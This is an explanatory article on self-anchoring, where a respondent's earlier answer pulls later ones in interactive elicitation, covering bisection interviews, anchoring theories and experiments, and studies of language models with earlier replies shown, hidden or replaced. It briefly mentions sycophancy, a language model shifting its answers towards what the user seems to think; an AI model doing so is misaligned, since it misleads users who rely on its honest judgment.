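# Self-anchoring in interactive elicitation of beliefs from people and language models

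## What self-anchoring is and how interactive elicitation works

Self-anchoring is the influence of a respondent's own earlier answer on a later one, beyond what the respondent's beliefs warrant. It is mainly a problem in interactive elicitation, where the choice or wording of later questions depends on earlier answers. Survey interviewers may use this method to ask about household wealth, and risk analysts may use it to interview engineers or doctors. The respondent may also be a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants. In all these cases the interviewer wants a number that the respondent already believed, but self-anchoring makes that number depend partly on how the interview went.

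Suppose an agency wants to know how many pairs of a seabird will breed on an island next spring, and sends an interviewer to an ecologist who has worked there for years. The interviewer wants her median, the number she thinks the true count is equally likely to be above or below. They agree that the count will be between 0 and 1,600. The interviewer asks whether it is more likely to be above or below 800, and she says below. Asked the same question about 400, then 600, then 500, she answers above, below and above. Her four answers narrow the range to between 500 and 600, and the interviewer writes down the midpoint, 550. This method of repeatedly splitting the remaining range in half and asking which half the value is in is called bisection.

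Now suppose that her median was 620 all along. Her answers at 800 and 400 were right, but at 600 she should have said "above". She had just decided that the count would be more than 400, and that number, still on her mind, acted as an anchor, a value that someone considers before making a judgment and that pulls the judgment towards it. The anchoring weight, w, measures the strength of the pull as the fraction of the distance from belief to anchor by which the answer shifts, where 0 means no shift and 1 means copying the anchor. With a modest w of 0.2, her working figure becomes 620 + 0.2 × (400 − 620) = 576, and she says "below 600". The interviewer then asks only about numbers under 600, so the recorded median is 70 pairs too low even though her last answer is accurate.

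### The vocabulary of elicitation

The ecologist's interview is an example of belief elicitation. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes elicitation as expressing an expert's knowledge as probability distributions for uncertain quantities. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) uses an older name, probability encoding, for extracting and quantifying a person's judgment about such quantities. The result is a subjective probability distribution, which consists of the probabilities that this respondent gives to the possible values, so two competent ecologists can have different distributions.

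A quantile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. The median has half the probability below it, the lower quartile a quarter and the upper quartile three quarters. An interviewer can name a probability and ask for the value that goes with it, which the review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) calls the variable interval method, or name a value and ask for its probability, which it calls the fixed interval method. Variable interval questions may need explaining. One example in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) asks the expert for a value that a patient's probability of getting blood clots is equally likely to be below or above. Questions like the ecologist's, which need only "above" or "below", are easier to answer, but getting one quantile takes several of them.

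(The elicitation literature also uses "bisection" in a slightly different sense. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the bisection method consists of asking the expert outright for the medians of successive intervals: the median of the whole range, then the median of each half, which gives the quartiles. The splitting is the same, but the expert supplies the numbers.)

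Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If an expert gives many ranges and is 95% sure of each, about 95% of them should contain the true value. O'Hagan cites studies in which perhaps as few as 65% did. One explanation he offers is that interviewers often ask for a best estimate before they ask for the range, and people then don't move far enough from their estimate. That would be self-anchoring. He treats the general pattern, in which someone makes two related judgments in a row and the first acts as an anchor for the second, as the standard case of anchoring.

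The term "self-anchoring" also has two unrelated uses. The psychologist Hadley Cantril's "self-anchoring scale" is a ladder whose top and bottom rungs stand for the best and worst lives the respondent can imagine. Respondents say which rung they are on now. The scale is "self-anchoring" because each person defines its ends. Other psychologists use the term for judging other people by oneself, as when someone who likes a joke overestimates how many others will like it.

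### How one answer reaches the next

An earlier answer can affect a later one through memory, quotation or selection. Memory plays a part when the ecologist recalls that she said "above 400". With quotation, the interviewer repeats her answer in the next question ("You said more than 400. Would you go as high as 600?"), so it can affect her even if she doesn't remember giving it. With selection, her answer determines which question the interviewer asks next. Because she said "below 600", the interviewer asked her about 500 and never about 700.

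Selection can affect the result even when the respondent has no access to the old answer, which memory and quotation both require. If the ecologist left after the third question, a colleague with exactly the same beliefs could take her place without knowing her answers. The colleague would be asked about 500 and truthfully say "above", and the interviewer would write down 550. The mistake at 600 would affect the result even though nothing had biased the colleague's judgment at this last step. The new question also presents a new number, which can itself become an anchor. Making the respondent forget would therefore block memory, but it would not stop the interviewer from quoting old answers or using them to choose questions.

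Such forgetting is easy to arrange with language models. Talking to a model does not normally change the model itself, so its only memory between calls is its context, the text it receives along with the question. When a chat assistant seems to remember what it said five minutes ago, the software has sent the whole conversation again, including the assistant's replies, with the new message at the end. Products that "remember" a user from week to week mostly do so by adding saved notes to the same text. If the software leaves out the earlier replies, the model has no record of them. A session in which the model receives none of its earlier answers is called a fresh context.

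Researchers can therefore run the same interview with and without memory. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked a model a question and followed it with four requests to elaborate, sending the full history each time. For comparison, Harshavardhan also asked the model the same question five times, each time in a fresh context. Researchers can also change the model's record of its earlier replies, which they can't do with the ecologist. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) replaced each earlier reply with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length and kept everything the user had written, to test whether the old replies swayed the final answer.

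Self-anchoring appears as a change in how much a model's answers agree, or in how they err, when its earlier answer is in context. Agreement between answers given in two fresh contexts is not self-anchoring, because we would expect the same model to answer the same question similarly.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The idea of an anchor comes from experiments in which people were given a number before they made an estimate. In the best-known one, which the essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* retells, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. They published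 this in 1974, together with a result closer to self-anchoring, in which students produced their own anchors. Students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and their median answer was 512. Students who saw the same product written from 8 down to 1 gave a median of 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few figures, which gave a higher number when the product started from 8, and did not adjust far enough from the result.

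Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) turned the wheel-of-fortune design into a measurement. They first had a calibration group estimate a set of quantities with no anchor. They then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people. According to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 53 Berkeley students served in the calibration group and 103 in the anchored condition, with 15 quantities to estimate. The anchoring index is the gap between the two anchored groups' median estimates, divided by the gap between the anchors:

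index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune this gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

If people who would otherwise answer *b* answer *b* + w(*a* − *b*) after seeing an anchor *a*, then the difference between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups is w times the distance between the anchors. The index therefore equals w, and the researcher can calculate it without knowing *b*, which cannot be observed. This assumes that the two groups started with the same beliefs, which random assignment justifies, and that high and low anchors have the same weight, which may not be true. *What have I just done?* recounts that one of the 1995 questions was about the length of the Mississippi River, with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. The essay *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reports median answers of 300 miles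 after the low anchor, 1,500 after the high one and 800 with no anchor, which gives an index of 0.62. Calculated separately from the unanchored median, the weight is 0.68 for the low anchor and 0.58 for the high one.

Anchoring in general has held up very well. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after they corrected for publication bias. But they also found signs that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number, as it was with the wheel. The LessWrong essay on replications reaches much the same conclusion. A project with about 5,000 participants reproduced the effect for four estimation questions, while two attempts to use openly rolled dice to anchor the prices people put on goods found no effect.

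This weakens the wheel of fortune as a demonstration more than it weakens the case for self-anchoring. An interviewee's earlier answer concerns the same quantity or a related one, and the interviewee took it seriously enough to give it as an answer, whereas the wheel's number is random. It is a separate question whether an earlier answer influences later ones in the same way as a number from someone else. Psychologists distinguish anchors supplied by the experimenter from self-generated ones. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, illustrate the self-generated kind with a person who is asked about an animal's gestation period and first thinks of nine months. An earlier answer in an interview is a self-generated anchor that the respondent has also stated to the interviewer.

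### What else can make answers hang together

Because an earlier answer is relevant, it is also harder to say when its influence is an error. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) studied 549 players of a mobile game who forecast things like share prices and flight times. It found an average anchoring index of 0.61, against 0.49 in the 1995 study. But its anchors were true, relevant facts, such as the highest or lowest price of the share on the same day a week earlier. Some influence from such facts is warranted, and the index includes it. For example, a player who raises a forecast after learning last week's high is not obviously making a mistake.

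In an interview, most of the agreement between answers is warranted. The ecologist says "below 800" and "above 400" because both answers follow from the same belief. Thinking about one question may also remind her of a bad winter that bears on the next, and then her later answer should change. A respondent can always justify moving toward a questioner's number on the grounds that the questioner might know something. That justification is weaker for her own earlier answer, which came from the same beliefs and adds no evidence to them. But if she worked carefully through the records before the first answer and has since forgotten the details, that answer is the best summary of them she has left, and she is right to rely on it. The same is true of a language model whose earlier answer is still in the context when the reasoning behind it is not. This is why the definition includes the words "beyond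 what the respondent's beliefs warrant", and why consistent answers alone don't show whether a respondent is self-anchoring.

Self-anchoring is different from deference to the questioner. In language models, this deference is called sycophancy, the tendency to shift towards whatever the user seems to think. Harshavardhan tried to avoid it by using follow-ups that expressed neither agreement nor doubt, such as asking for more detail or for the main reasons. But even if an interviewer hides every opinion, respondents can still anchor on their own earlier answers. The two effects are hardest to separate when the interviewer quotes an earlier answer, because a question like "You said 400. Are you sure?" both repeats the answer and suggests it was wrong.

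Ordinary question-order effects can arise whatever the respondent answered. O'Hagan asked people attending his courses for the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and for the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people got the 8 million question first, and about 90 got the 2 million question first. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities, on average, to *both* questions, and the pattern held across ten courses with a single inversion. For the first question, the cause must be the number in it, since respondents had no earlier answer to anchor on. The cause is less clear for the second question. Anyone who has given 30% to "more than 8 million" must, to be coherent, give at least 30% to "more than 2 million", so respondents' own first answers may have kept their second answers high. The ecologist's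 400 is ambiguous in the same way, because the interviewer supplied the number but chose it in response to her answer about 800.

To separate the two, a researcher has to keep the questions the same and change only the answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) does this with language models. The researcher asks the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, writes "Yes" or "No" in place of the model's reply, and then asks a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differ by a single token (the unit of text that a model processes), so any difference in the second answer must come from the first. Some of the shift may still be warranted, because in the main version of the experiment the model had instructions to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, and a "Yes" on chess is some evidence about what sort of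 adult that is. Armstrong also ran the test with the model as an ordinary assistant, where this objection is weaker.

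## Why a person's earlier answer pulls the next one

Psychologists disagree about how an anchor affects a person's thinking. Some think the person starts from the anchor when searching for an answer. Others think the anchor brings certain facts to mind, or makes other numbers seem larger or smaller. Most of their experiments used anchors that the experimenter supplied. For self-anchoring, the question is whether each explanation still works when the anchor is an answer the ecologist gave a minute ago.

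### Adjustment that stops too early

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust it, but not far enough. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later developed this idea for anchors that people generate themselves. For example, when asked for the freezing point of vodka, many people first think of 0°C, where water freezes. They know that vodka freezes at a lower temperature, so they try lower figures until one seems plausible. A person who would accept anything between −30 and −10°C would stop at −10, the first plausible figure they reach, although the middle of the range is −20. People who know less have a wider plausible range, so they stop sooner.

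In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2001) asked participants to describe how they reached their answers. Participants mentioned adjusting from anchors they had thought of themselves, but never from anchors the experimenter gave them. In two further experiments, participants nodded or shook their heads while answering. Nodding should make people more willing to accept a value, so they stop adjusting sooner. Participants who nodded gave answers closer to the anchor than those who shook their heads, but only when the anchor was their own.

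If adjusting takes effort, people who try harder should get further from the anchor. Norris (2019) describes a 2005 experiment in which Epley and Gilovich asked people twelve questions, six with self-generated anchors and six with anchors from the experimenter. Warning people in advance made them move further from their own anchors but not from the experimenter's. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier work in which paying people for accuracy usually produced the same pattern. Time pressure, distraction and alcohol made people adjust less.

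These findings suggested that supplied anchors work through something other than adjustment. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The effect of accuracy motivation on anchoring and adjustment*, concluded instead that people adjust from both self-generated and supplied anchors. People know that vodka freezes below 0°C, but someone who has just seen a number on a wheel may not know whether the true answer is above or below it. Trying harder can then move some people's answers in the wrong direction, so the average hardly changes. When people did know the direction, wanting to be accurate moved their answers further from supplied anchors too. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2019), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, add that people also adjust too little because, when unsure, they dislike giving answers that seem extreme.

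People know that the 0°C in the vodka question is wrong as soon as they think of it, whereas a respondent has endorsed her earlier answer in an interview. Suppose the ecologist has said that her median is about 550, and the interviewer later asks for it again in other words. She finds 550 plausible when she first checks it, so she has nothing to adjust, and the theory predicts that she will repeat it. But she would also repeat it if 550 were simply what she believed.

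The theory explains more when the earlier answer cannot be right for the new question. If the interviewer next asks for a number that the count has only a 5% chance of exceeding, the ecologist knows that it must be more than 550. She moves up from there and may stop too soon, which is how O'Hagan explains ranges that are too narrow. Bisection is similar, because by saying "above 400" she has rejected 400 as her median and knows to move up. The findings about warnings and payments apply less safely to interviews, because effort helps people move away from a number they already reject, while a respondent who still believes her first answer sees no reason to leave it.

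### Stopping early because thinking is costly

Lieder and colleagues asked whether it might be sensible to stop early. In their model, a person's knowledge makes some values more probable than others, but the person can explore these values only in small steps. At each step the person considers a small change to the current estimate. The change is more likely to go through if the new value is more probable and the old one less so. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters and the estimate is correct on average. But each step takes time, so the best number of steps, t, is the one that minimises

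expected error after t steps + t × cost of one step

where the error is the distance between the estimate and the true value. Lieder and colleagues calculate that the best number is very small, which leaves the answer biased towards the starting point.

A simplified version shows how this produces an anchoring weight. Suppose that the ecologist starts from 400, that her knowledge points to 620, that each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and that she minds the effort of a step as much as an error of 10 pairs. The first step moves her estimate 44 pairs and the seventh moves it nearly 12, but an eighth would move it only 9, so she stops after seven. Her answer is then about 574, which puts a weight of 0.21 on the starting value.

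In Epley and Gilovich's account, people stop adjusting at the first plausible value. In this account, the number of steps depends on how much an error matters and how valuable time is, and the anchor need not be a value that the person rejects. This fits self-anchoring well, because an earlier answer is relevant, probably not far off, and takes no effort to produce, which makes it a good place to start. But the compromise is good only for the respondent, since the ecologist saves herself some thinking while the agency is left with the error.

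The model accounts for ten findings about anchoring, including the different effects of payment on self-generated and supplied anchors, but several of those findings have since become doubtful.

### Tests of whether effort matters

Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, repeated the main experiments on effort in three studies with 653 participants. Anchoring was robust, but its strength did not depend on warnings, cognitive load (a second task that takes up attention) or how much participants enjoyed thinking hard. This was true of both self-generated and supplied anchors. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists a 2021 attempt by Kroworsch and colleagues, who found evidence against the idea that warnings increase adjustment from self-generated anchors.

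Time pressure should also strengthen anchoring, since people with less time can take fewer steps. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 898 participants, all with supplied anchors. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a certain figure, and about half of them had a limit of roughly two minutes. In another, 368 people had either seven seconds for each question or as long as they liked, and the limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2. Anchoring was strong in both experiments, but time pressure did not strengthen it. The river experiment is the less convincing of the two, because people with the time limit answered about twice as fast but did not report feeling more hurried. Across all four experiments, the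 correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

Other evidence suggests that effort does matter. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* (preregistered, 1,968 participants) found that anchors from the experimenter had a larger effect when participants were under cognitive load and when the anchors were more extreme. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates incentives with weaker anchoring, though the studies it compares also differed in other ways. The evidence that effort matters is therefore now better for supplied anchors than for self-generated ones, the reverse of what Epley and Gilovich proposed. These experiments give interviewers little reason to expect that a warning or a bonus will prevent self-anchoring.

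### Recalling facts that fit the anchor

Adjustment does not easily explain one result of Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment. Only 15% of the unanchored group had given estimates below the low anchor, but when other people were asked whether the true value was higher or lower than that anchor, many more than 15% said "lower". The high anchor had the matching effect. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, point out that these people had not yet given any estimate that they could have adjusted. They might still have adjusted one silently, as the ecologist did with her working figure. The result also matters for bisection, because it shows that anchoring can affect even answers as short as "higher" or "lower".

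The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that the comparison changes which facts a person has in mind, an effect they called selective accessibility. To decide whether the seabird count will be above 400, the ecologist considers whether it could *be* 400 and thinks of reasons why it might, such as a hard winter or a shortage of fish. Even if she rejects 400, those reasons are now easier to recall than others, so they weigh too heavily when she considers the next number.

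Chapman and Johnson describe several experiments. In one, people considered a number as the height or width of the Brandenburg Gate and then estimated one of the two. The number affected the estimate only if both concerned the same dimension, as we would expect if considering a height brought to mind facts about height but not width. In another, people said whether the average yearly temperature in Germany was above or below either 5°C or 20°C, and then had to recognise words. The 5°C group recognised words like "cold" and "snow" faster, and the 20°C group recognised words like "hot" and "sun" faster. People who had compared the length of the river Elbe with a high figure listed more thoughts that implied a long river.

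If anchoring comes from thinking of a one-sided set of facts, thinking of the other side should reduce it. Chapman and Johnson prompted people to consider how the thing they were judging differed from the anchor, and this reduced anchoring. Prompts to consider similarities had no effect, presumably because people were already doing that. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, tested another prediction of the theory. If the final question would bring to mind the same facts as the earlier comparison, the comparison adds nothing and should not cause anchoring. They found that this overlap undermined anchoring, which supports the theory.

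Other results count against this theory. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon repeated the Brandenburg Gate experiment with more statistical power and found that a number for one dimension did affect estimates of the other. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues regard the whole theory as falsified, citing work by Harris and colleagues in 2019 and by Štěpán Bahník in 2021. That seems too strong a verdict on the general idea that people remember some facts better than others, but the original experiments are no longer good evidence for it.

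Selective recall would explain self-anchoring more easily than adjustment does. A respondent who endorsed an estimate has usually just thought of reasons for it, and those reasons can influence her next answer even if she forgets the figure. The reasons may all be true, but her answer is still biased because she hasn't recalled the facts she would have thought of if she had started from a different estimate.

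### Changing how large the numbers seem

In Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how large other numbers on the same scale seem, but not what a person thinks about the object being judged. Someone who has just thought about a wolf's weight in pounds will find 1,000 pounds enormous. If they picture a giraffe as heavy but not enormous, they will estimate its weight at less than 1,000 pounds.

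This theory is especially relevant here because its main experiments use people's own answers as anchors. Participants estimate one thing and then another, which psychologists call sequential anchoring. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, repeated one of these experiments online and analysed answers from 835 people. Those who estimated only a giraffe's weight gave 1,131 pounds on average. Those who first estimated an elephant's weight in pounds gave 1,488, while those who first estimated it in tons gave 1,065, not significantly different from the giraffe-only group. The earlier answer raised the next one only when it was in pounds, so thinking about a very heavy animal was not enough.

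These results fit scale distortion, but another group estimated the elephant in tons and then also said whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant. This group gave 1,588 pounds. Perhaps the comparison led them to convert tons into pounds. To rule that out, Harris and Speekenbrink had people estimate a wolf's weight in pounds, say whether a giraffe is heavier, and then estimate the giraffe's *height* in feet. Their average was 16.5 feet, against 19.8 for people who had no earlier questions. Pounds can't be converted into feet, so conversion can't explain the difference. In a third experiment, which replaced the wolf with a random weight, a low weight reduced the height estimates but a high one did not raise them.

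The pull also depends on what the first answer was about. *Anchoring in sequential judgments* (Frederick and Mochon, 2013) reports that estimating a raccoon's weight affected people's next estimate of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight did not. Two low estimates in a row had more effect than one. The added effect of the second estimate is hard to explain by adjustment, since a person can start from only one number.

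### People's own estimates as anchors

*Variations on anchoring* (Bahník, Houdek and colleagues, 2019) tested sequential anchoring on a wider range of questions. The researchers analysed data from 388 people in a laboratory, each of whom completed 22 trials on 22 different scales, such as kilograms, kilometres per hour and degrees. Every trial ended with an estimate of a target, such as the weight of a donkey. Each person did two trials in each of 11 conditions, which differed in what came before that estimate. In the control condition, nothing came before it. In the others, participants might first estimate the weight of a fox (a low anchor) or an elephant (a high one). The researchers left one scale, monthly rainfall, out of the analysis because most people thought the low anchor was higher than the high one.

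The table gives the average shift in the target estimate compared with the control condition. Shifts are in standard deviations of the control answers, after a transformation that limits the influence of extreme estimates. A shift of +0.15 moves a typical answer from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 56th.

| Before estimating the donkey, participants... | Shift with fox (low) | Shift with elephant (high) |
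|---|---|---|
| estimated the other animal | −0.10 (p = .147) | +0.15 (p = .016) |
| estimated it and said which of the two is heavier | −0.18 (p = .019) | +0.20 (p = .005) |
| only said which of the two is heavier | −0.06 (p = .241) | +0.01 (p = .804) |
| thought of reference points, then estimated it | −0.04 (p = .544) | +0.01 (p = .854) |

When the earlier answer was a plain estimate, only the upward shift was statistically significant on its own. The difference between the low and high conditions, about 0.25, was also significant (p = .003), so the experiment shows a modest effect of people's own answers. The average difference between high and low anchors in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is roughly three times as large, though the two measures differ slightly. Even so, the pull is hard to justify, because guessing about an elephant gave participants no new evidence.

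When people also compared the two animals, both shifts were larger and significant, but the increase over the plain estimates could have been chance (p = .09). The comparison by itself had no significant effect. This is a problem for selective recall, because thinking about how a donkey resembles an elephant should bring to mind some heavy features of donkeys even if no one mentions kilograms.

The last row of the table shows a test of a remedy. Before the first question, participants estimated the weights of both the fox and the elephant and imagined the two figures on a numerical scale. If anchors work by distorting the scale, two fixed points on it should reduce the distortion. Afterwards neither anchor had a significant effect, and the reduction in anchoring was significant (p = .01). It is less clear why the remedy worked. Thinking of both animals also gives people two anchors that pull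 in opposite directions, and just estimating both weights, without imagining the scale, was not detectably worse. But in that simpler condition the first estimate changed the second, whereas the reference points did not change the anchor estimates. Bahník and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference points worked in a different way.

When people estimated the weights of both the fox and the elephant before the donkey's, the more recent estimate seemed to have more influence. Donkey estimates shifted by +0.12 after fox then elephant and by +0.02 after elephant then fox, but neither shift was significant and the difference between the two orders was only suggestive (p = .09). The evidence that one anchor affects the next was stronger. People who had just estimated the elephant's weight gave fox estimates that were 0.17 standard deviations heavier (p < .001).

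Earlier estimates also affected yes-or-no judgments. Some comparisons were less obvious than whether an elephant is heavier than a donkey. Across all the high anchors, people who had just estimated the anchor had about a third the odds of correctly judging which of the two quantities was greater, compared with people who had only made the comparison. There was no such effect for the low anchors.

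### Which number has more influence

If each new number distorts the scale afresh, the last number a person considered should matter most. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people. For each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, a device like a slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether the object was larger or smaller than that many metres. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated the objects' sizes in the same order, so 12 other questions in metres separated each random number from the estimate it might affect.

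The random anchors still had a strong effect. Going from the lowest possible anchor to the highest raised the estimate by 234 metres, an anchoring weight of about 0.23. The participant's previous estimate had far less influence. A difference of 1,000 metres in that estimate went with a difference of only 35 metres in the next one, a weight of about 0.03. Even this may not have been anchoring, since people sometimes give similar answers in a row for other reasons. So scale distortion cannot be the main cause of anchoring after a comparison, although Bahník accepts that it explains sequential anchoring better than the other theories do.

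Selective recall fits this result well, because facts about the Eiffel Tower could stay in mind through 12 questions about other things. Adjustment also fits if people remembered the random numbers. The objects varied widely, including a football field, a ship and a waterfall, which may have weakened the pull of one estimate on the next. Even so, the contrast matters for interviews. A respondent's figure for one quantity may barely affect her figure for a different one, while a number she has compared with the quantity itself can influence her much later. Bisection consists entirely of such comparisons, so the ecologist's 400 is a greater risk than, say, an earlier estimate of the number of seals.

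### Repeating the last response

An earlier answer can also affect the next one when neither contains a number. In perception experiments, people who judge a series of sights, sounds or tastes tend to report each as similar to the one before, even though the earlier judgment gives no reason to expect the next item to be similar. Researchers have found this with the number of dots in a display, the angle of lines and the taste of cheese.

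Wehrman, Wearden and Sowman (2020), in *Decisional carryover effects in interval timing*, studied how an earlier answer affects the next one when people judge durations. Participants first learned to recognise a short interval of 0.4 seconds and a long one of 1.1 seconds. They then saw intervals of lengths in between and said whether each was closer to the short or the long one. After answering "short", they were more likely to answer "short" again. A later experiment found the same tendency in judgments of size. Each experiment had only 20 participants, but earlier studies had found similar effects.

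The pull seems to come from the person's previous response rather than from what they perceived. Wehrman and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Wiener and colleagues in which a longer sound made the next one seem shorter, while answering "long" made another "long" more likely. Difficulty also matters. When Wehrman and colleagues made every other interval an exact copy of the short or long reference interval, the hard judgments pulled the easy ones that followed, but the easy judgments did not pull the hard ones. One explanation is that people who are unsure repeat their last answer.

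In bisection, this tendency would work against the pull of the earlier number. After the ecologist says "above 400", anchoring on 400 makes her more likely to say "below" when the interviewer asks about 600, while a habit of repeating herself makes her more likely to say "above". Experiments with intervals of about a second cannot show which effect would be stronger in a considered judgment about seabirds. But if people carry over their responses mainly from hard judgments, repetition should matter most near the end of the interview, when the remaining range is narrow and every question requires a hard judgment.

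## How to tell an anchoring effect from a stable belief

Consistent answers can come from self-anchoring or from a stable belief. If the ecologist gives her median as 620 and later that afternoon as 610, she may have anchored on her first answer, or she may have a settled view of about 615.

Asking more ecologists doesn't solve the problem. Say that each has a belief *b* and gives *b* + *e*₁ as her first answer, where *e*₁ is a random slip. If the first answer pulls the second with weight w, her second answer is *b* + w*e*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₂ is a new slip. A researcher who plots second answers against first answers will find a line with

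slope = (variance of beliefs + w × variance of first slips) ÷ (variance of beliefs + variance of first slips)

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 100 pairs and slips have a standard deviation of 50, the slope is 0.80 with no self-anchoring and 0.84 with a self-anchoring weight w of 0.2. But the slope would also be 0.84 with no self-anchoring if the standard deviation of slips were 44. The correlation between answers is therefore almost no help in estimating w. To learn more, the researcher has to change the first answer, or something that leads to it, without changing beliefs.

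### How a choice can seem to change a preference

Psychologists ran into this problem with an experimental design from 1956. Participants rank a set of objects, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. On average, the chosen object moves up and the rejected one moves down. Psychologists called this spreading and took it as evidence that people change their preferences to justify their choices. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that spreading would appear even if nobody's preferences changed.

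A chosen picture can gain on a rejected one between two rankings even if no one has changed their mind. In a simple example, a hundred people each rank a picture of a harbour 7th and a picture of a garden 9th, but these rankings are only rough. In truth, 75 of the people prefer the harbour by four places and 25 prefer the garden by four places. The average true gap is (75 × 4 − 25 × 4) ÷ 100 = 2 places in favour of the harbour, so the first ranking was right on average. Everyone now chooses the picture they really prefer, then ranks the pictures again, this time exactly according to their preferences. For the 75, the chosen picture's lead grows from two places to four. For the 25, the chosen picture goes from two places behind to four ahead, a gain of six. The average gain is (75 × 2 + 25 × 6) ÷ 100 = 3 places.

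Sorting people by what they chose is a mistake, because a choice reflects part of a preference that the first ranking missed, and the second ranking reflects it too. The usual control group, which ranked twice without choosing, did not correct this, because researchers compared it only with the people who had chosen the higher-ranked object. In the example, those 75 people show a gain of two places, while a control group with the same mix of preferences shows none.

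Chen and Risen tested this on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and by 1.75 in the second, where the choice came too late to affect the rankings. The difference between the groups was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and by 0.94 for those who chose afterwards (p = .06), so choosing may have had some effect of its own.

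The same reasoning undermined a study of four-year-olds and monkeys. Each chose between two of three equally liked items, then between the rejected item and the remaining one. The researchers expected the rejected item to be chosen half the time if preferences were stable, but children chose it only 37% of the time. However, three of the six possible orders of preference fit the first choice, and only one of those three ranks the rejected item above the remaining one, so the researchers should have expected about 33%.

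Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is wrong as stated, although it holds in a special case. They also point out that spreading appears in designs without the flaw, such as those where people only believe they have made a choice, so choices may well change preferences. But neither the numerical example nor the spreading among students who had not yet chosen depends on the theorem. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that researchers were still publishing studies with the old design and ignoring the criticism.

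Anyone who studies interviews can make the same mistake. Ecologists who say "above 400" will later give higher estimates than those who say "below 400", even if saying so didn't affect them.

### Designs that separate influence from belief

One solution is to randomise the starting question, as some survey researchers have done with questions about money. The interviewer tosses a coin to decide whether to ask first about 400 or 1,000. The two groups of ecologists then have similar beliefs on average, so the starting question must have caused any systematic difference between their final answers. This difference combines the effects of memory, quotation and selection with ordinary anchoring, which is the pull of the number in the first question.

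To study selection, a researcher can use a yoked design, in which a second ecologist is asked the list of questions that a first ecologist's answers produced, regardless of what the second one says. Suppose the researcher assigns such lists at random, and ecologists whose list runs downwards from 600 finish lower than those whose list runs upwards. The questions must have made the difference, because these ecologists' own answers didn't affect which questions they got. But the design doesn't remove the effects of memory, and the numbers in the questions can still act as anchors. The list may also seem odd to an ecologist who has just said "above 600" and is then asked about 500, and she might conclude that the interviewer thinks she was wrong.

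The effect of quoting a respondent's earlier answer is easier to isolate. The interviewer asks everyone the same questions but repeats the earlier answer to only half of the respondents. People may remember their answer without hearing it again, so this comparison measures only what quotation adds to memory. With a language model, deleting the answer from the context removes both the quotation and the memory, and researchers have compared shown and hidden answers in this way.

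A more powerful method is to replace the earlier answer, as Armstrong did with language models. If the replacement is random, the respondent's belief can't explain any later difference in answers. This method measures the combined effect of memory and quotation, but it misses the effect of selection unless the false answer also determines the next question. With people, it also requires the respondent to accept the false answer as her own.

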